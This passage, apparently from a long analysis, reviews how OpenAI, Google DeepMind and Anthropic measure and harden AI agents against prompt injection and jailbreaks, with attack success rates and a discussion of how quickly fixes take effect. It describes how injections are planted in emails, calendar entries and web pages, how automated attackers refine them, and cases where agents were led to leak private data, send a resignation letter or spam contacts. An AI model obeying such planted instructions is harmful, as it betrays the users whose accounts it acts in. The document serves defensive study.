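OpenAI published the Gray Swan result, but the attacks came from outside the company. Most of the other evidence comes only from OpenAI, including GPT-Red's 84% success rate, the 0.05% and 3.77% figures, the sixfold improvement and the claim that ordinary abilities did not decline. TechRepublic notes that independent testing has yet to show how well the GPT-5.6 results carry over to other applications.

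For jailbreaks, OpenAI has begun testing with attackers that it did not use in training. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data. Another test used adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training, and Astra did better on it than earlier models. Testing injections with separate attackers too would make those results much easier to interpret.

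### Whether defence can keep up

OpenAI hopes that stronger models will make better attackers, which will make the next models more robust. This can work only if breaking a model becomes harder fast enough to matter, and earlier research offers mixed evidence that it will.

Howe and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. In the classification models they studied, when the defender's compute doubled, the compute the attacker needed always rose, but by less than double. If, for illustration, the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's by only 41%, and the defender would need four times as much compute to double the attacker's.

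The defender did even worse when the attack was new. In one experiment, Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers to resist strings of characters placed at one point in a message. Larger models also resisted the strings when they were moved slightly, but no model did so reliably when they were moved to the beginning. Similarly, GPT-5.6 has a very low failure rate against the attacker it trained on and a much higher one against others.

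Their longer-run projection is more hopeful. The attacker has the advantage against any one model, but larger models started from a better position, and the balance of resources each side needed shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more resources than defending.

That is far from certain, because the trend comes from classifiers, which only have to assign a label. An agent reads long documents, uses tools and has many more ways to go wrong. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen models of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, under two kinds of jailbreak and found that the benefit of size depended on the attack. In the figures from Schneier, Sol's lead over Terra and Luna fits the idea that more capable models cope better with unfamiliar attacks, but Sol's near tie with GPT-5.5 does not.

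OpenAI could test the projection on its own models. It would need to train models of several sizes, each with several different amounts of GPT-Red's data, and measure how much effort it takes to break each one with an attacker that wasn't used to train any of them.

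## Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas: hardening products already in use

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before releasing the model. Once an agent is released, its developer has to harden it while people rely on it and attackers look for weaknesses. Google has described how it does this for its Gemini models, which can read a user's email and calendar. OpenAI has also described this work for Atlas, the browser whose agent sent the unwanted resignation letter, and Anthropic has published results for several versions of its browser agent, Claude in Chrome.

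### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini on successful injections

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models and uses the results to improve them. In the test scenario, Gemini has access to a user's private information, and an attacker can put text in an email or calendar entry. The user makes an ordinary request that leads Gemini to read this text. The attack succeeds if Gemini then sends the private information to the attacker.

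Google DeepMind continuously runs four automated attackers against older and new versions of Gemini to search for injections that work. One is TAP, which the EvoDefense and PIPETTE tests also used. Another is an actor–critic method, in which a model proposes an injection, receives a score for how close it came to working, and uses that score to guide its next proposal.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing successful injections from the automated attackers. In each scenario, the correct output was a safe answer to the user's original request. For instance, if a user asked for a summary of an email, Gemini would learn to summarise it without acting on the instruction hidden inside. Google DeepMind says the training did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks.

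The training cut the attack success rate of injections fixed in advance from 92% to 18%. But when attackers could adapt their injections to the hardened model, the rate was as high as 94.6%.

The training data had also come from automated attackers, so Gemini had already been trained on attacks made with similar methods. The model seems to have learned to resist many of the injections the attackers had already found, but not the ones they found later.

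The training may still have made attacks harder, because an attacker whose old injections fail has to search for new ones. Google (2025) argues that its defences as a whole push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect or take more resources. ASR doesn't measure the attacker's effort, since an injection found on the 500th attempt counts the same as one found on the fifth.

Google DeepMind also tested defences that don't change the model's weights, but add text to the prompt or filter what the model reads. One of them, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Another, self-reflection, has the model check its own response. Both worked well against fixed injections but became much less effective once the attackers adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested 12 published defences.

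Adding text worked better when combined with the training. With a warning in the hardened model's prompt, ASR was 6.2%. The 94.6% is the highest figure for adapted attacks, so the warning alone does not explain the gap between the two numbers. But it makes sense that a warning would help a model that has already practised ignoring injected instructions.

Google adds several more defenses in the product. Classifiers look for injections, and extra instructions restate the user's task to Gemini. The system also removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm certain actions and notifies users when it has blocked something. Removing a link can prevent a data leak even if the model has followed the injection, because the link would have carried the stolen information.

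### Google's catalogue of attacks

By 2026, Google had made this a routine that covers more than the model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify its technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it.

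This catalogue records attacks and lists an owner for each. The duplicate check and technique labels should also give Google some idea of how varied the attacks are.

A Google system called Simula then writes variants of each attack, much as Peng and colleagues did in *Rapid Response*. Google uses the variants to retrain its filters, revise the instructions it gives to models that act as defences, and harden Gemini itself. For urgent threats, engineers can change a central set of rules, for example to block a text pattern or stop the agent from using certain tools one after another. Gavish says these "point fixes" take effect faster than an updated model could.

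Google splits the synthetic data into training and validation sets. Gavish doesn't say whether variants of the same attack can appear in both. If they do, the validation would measure little beyond level 1.

Google tests a defence by simulating attacks on its products with the defence switched on and then off. This isolates the effect of one filter or prompt, which OpenAI could not do by comparing GPT-5.6 with older models. Gavish reports that model hardening reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. According to VentureBeat, Gemini 3's model card lists prompt injection under mitigations and gives no figures either.

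### From a malicious email to a new version of Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that several users had posted successful prompt injections within days. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the company had systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Users could also run the agent without access to their accounts, or watch it work on sensitive sites.

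In December, OpenAI explained how it was looking for attacks before outsiders found them. The resignation email came from a language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. This attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the agent as though it had come across the text and returned a trace of the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version.

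The trace shows how far the agent got and what stopped it, which a yes/no result does not. OpenAI does not show outsiders its agents' full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

OpenAI says the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Discovering these strategies doesn't show how well the agent resists new ones after training.

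OpenAI used the resignation attack to harden Atlas further. The company trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users when it published its account. OpenAI says a new class of attack prompted the update, but it does not say whether the resignation email belonged to that class.

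The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, though OpenAI doesn't say which. The confirmation step is an obvious candidate. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, but doesn't explain why this failed to stop the resignation letter.

The same process can start from a real attack. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can have its own attacker imitate the technique and train the model on the results.

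OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Some outside experts go further and call the risks "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI claims only that repeated updates can make attacks on Atlas harder and more costly. Readers cannot check this claim because OpenAI published no ASR from before or after the update, no figure for benign utility and no measure of how long the fix took.

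### What happened to Atlas after the update

Researchers at the security company Zenity got past several of Atlas's protections and had the agent send spam to a user's WhatsApp contacts, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). They told OpenAI about the attack in January 2026, the month after it announced the update. Zenity found more than 20 flaws across products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and it considered Atlas the best protected of the browser tools it examined.

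This attack shows that determined outsiders could still take over the agent, but not how often they would succeed. It is also unclear whether the researchers developed the attack on the updated version or an earlier one. OpenAI said in August that it had deployed a fix "earlier this year".

Atlas stopped working soon afterwards, on 9 August, and OpenAI moved its agent features to the ChatGPT app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the extension has about 7 million users. OpenAI says the protections it added after Zenity's report also cover the browser features in the new app. The developer can still replay the old recorded attacks against a new product, whatever model runs it, although the pages and tools around the agent will have changed.

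OpenAI's later figures, including GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red, concern its models in general, not Atlas. VentureBeat reports that the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness to known injections, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is one minus the ASR, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

### Anthropic's measurements of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic began testing a browser agent with a small group of users in August 2025 and reported at the time that its first safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. For later models, it added reinforcement learning that exposed Claude to prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarded it for recognising them and refusing to follow them.

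In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only those in which the model encountered the injection.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
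| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model without safeguards, and Anthropic credits its training. But Opus 4.5 also differs from the other models in general ability, and no results are given for a version without the injection training. The effect of the improved safeguards is much clearer because the table compares each model with itself. The safeguards are mainly better classifiers, along with a better way of steering the model when a classifier detects an attack.

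Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means between 31 and 45 successes. Those could all have come from one badly protected environment, or from dozens of environments that the attacker broke once or twice each. Anthropic acknowledges that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published after the release of Opus 5 in July 2026, describes a permanent library to which Anthropic adds any attack that succeeds against a current model. Anthropic uses the library to train later models and update the safeguards. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use.

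Anthropic retired its original test because no attack in it succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without safeguards. A new test uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5.

The new test also shows how badly a safeguard can do against attacks it was not built for. The best safeguards of November 2025 lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%, a reduction of about 5%. Against the automated attacker in the earlier test, the improved safeguards had lowered it from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of about 80%. The attacks are not the only difference between the tests, since Anthropic also changed the grading and let the model reason before acting.

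Anthropic has since trained its probes, which scan web content before Claude acts on it, to recognise more types of attack. It has also added a classifier that compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match. This can stop an attack that nobody recognised as an injection. With both in place, no attack in the new test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

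The results are excellent, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the test attacks out of the library. Outside testers supply attacks for both the library and the tests, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with those testers' attacks. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the attackers could revise their injections against the current safeguards, so the zeros may have been measured only against fixed attacks.

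Other tests suggest that the answer depends a good deal on the set-up. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments, before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In Gray Swan's broader 15-attempt test, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

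### Attacks found by people

Anthropic said in November 2025 that human testers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI later compared GPT-Red with people and found that GPT-Red's attacks worked much more often. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI didn't measure how original the attacks were. Developers therefore have reason to keep collecting attacks from both people and automated systems.

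Gray Swan, which ran the public competition OpenAI took its scenarios from, began a new contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Anthropic says its library includes attacks from outside testers, but does not say whether it will train on entries to this contest.

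Such attacks are becoming harder to obtain. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

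### Why updating a live product is harder than a laboratory test

In most of the laboratory experiments, the researchers harden a model once, test it and stop. Attackers on a live product can respond to the update. They can't see the new weights, but they can retry their old injections and try to replace the ones that fail. Google DeepMind's adapted attacks and Anthropic's automated attacker of November 2025 simulate this. OpenAI's account of Atlas reports no test of this kind.

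Developers also have to retest models against old attacks, because a new model is not always more resistant than the one it replaces. GPT-5.5's lower score is one example. VentureBeat notes another: Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's injection tests for coding. It may be a mistake to drop a test completely once a model has passed it, because the test can still show that a later model is less resistant.

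Several versions of a model usually run at the same time, too. Some customers stay with an older model because it is cheaper or because they have built software around it, and training a new model doesn't protect them. In Anthropic's November results, Sonnet 4, the oldest model in the table, had an attack success rate of 2.0% with the improved safeguards, well below the 7.6% for the newer Opus 4.5 with the original ones. One update to the filters protected all four models, whereas hardening the weights would have required four training runs.

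None of the three companies reports how long it took to fix a particular injection. For Atlas, Zenity's January report and OpenAI's statement in early August show only that the fix took less than about seven months. Anthropic's estimate of 1 to 10 days for adjusting a filter applied to jailbreaks, not injections.

The delay can matter more than the quality of the final fix. Suppose agents encounter a new injection 1,000 times a day and obey it 4% of the time, so 40 attacks succeed each day. If the developer needs 30 days to train and release a resistant model, 1,200 attacks succeed in the meantime. If a simple rule blocks 80% of these attacks from the third day on, the total falls to 304.

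That assumes the attackers don't adapt. If, after day 10, they find a wording that avoids the rule, the number of successful attacks per day goes back to 40 and the total reaches 944. The quick rule still prevents 256 successful attacks, but most of its benefit depends on how long the attackers take to get round it. To estimate that, a developer would need to record when each fix went live and when the first attack got past it. None of these companies has published those dates.
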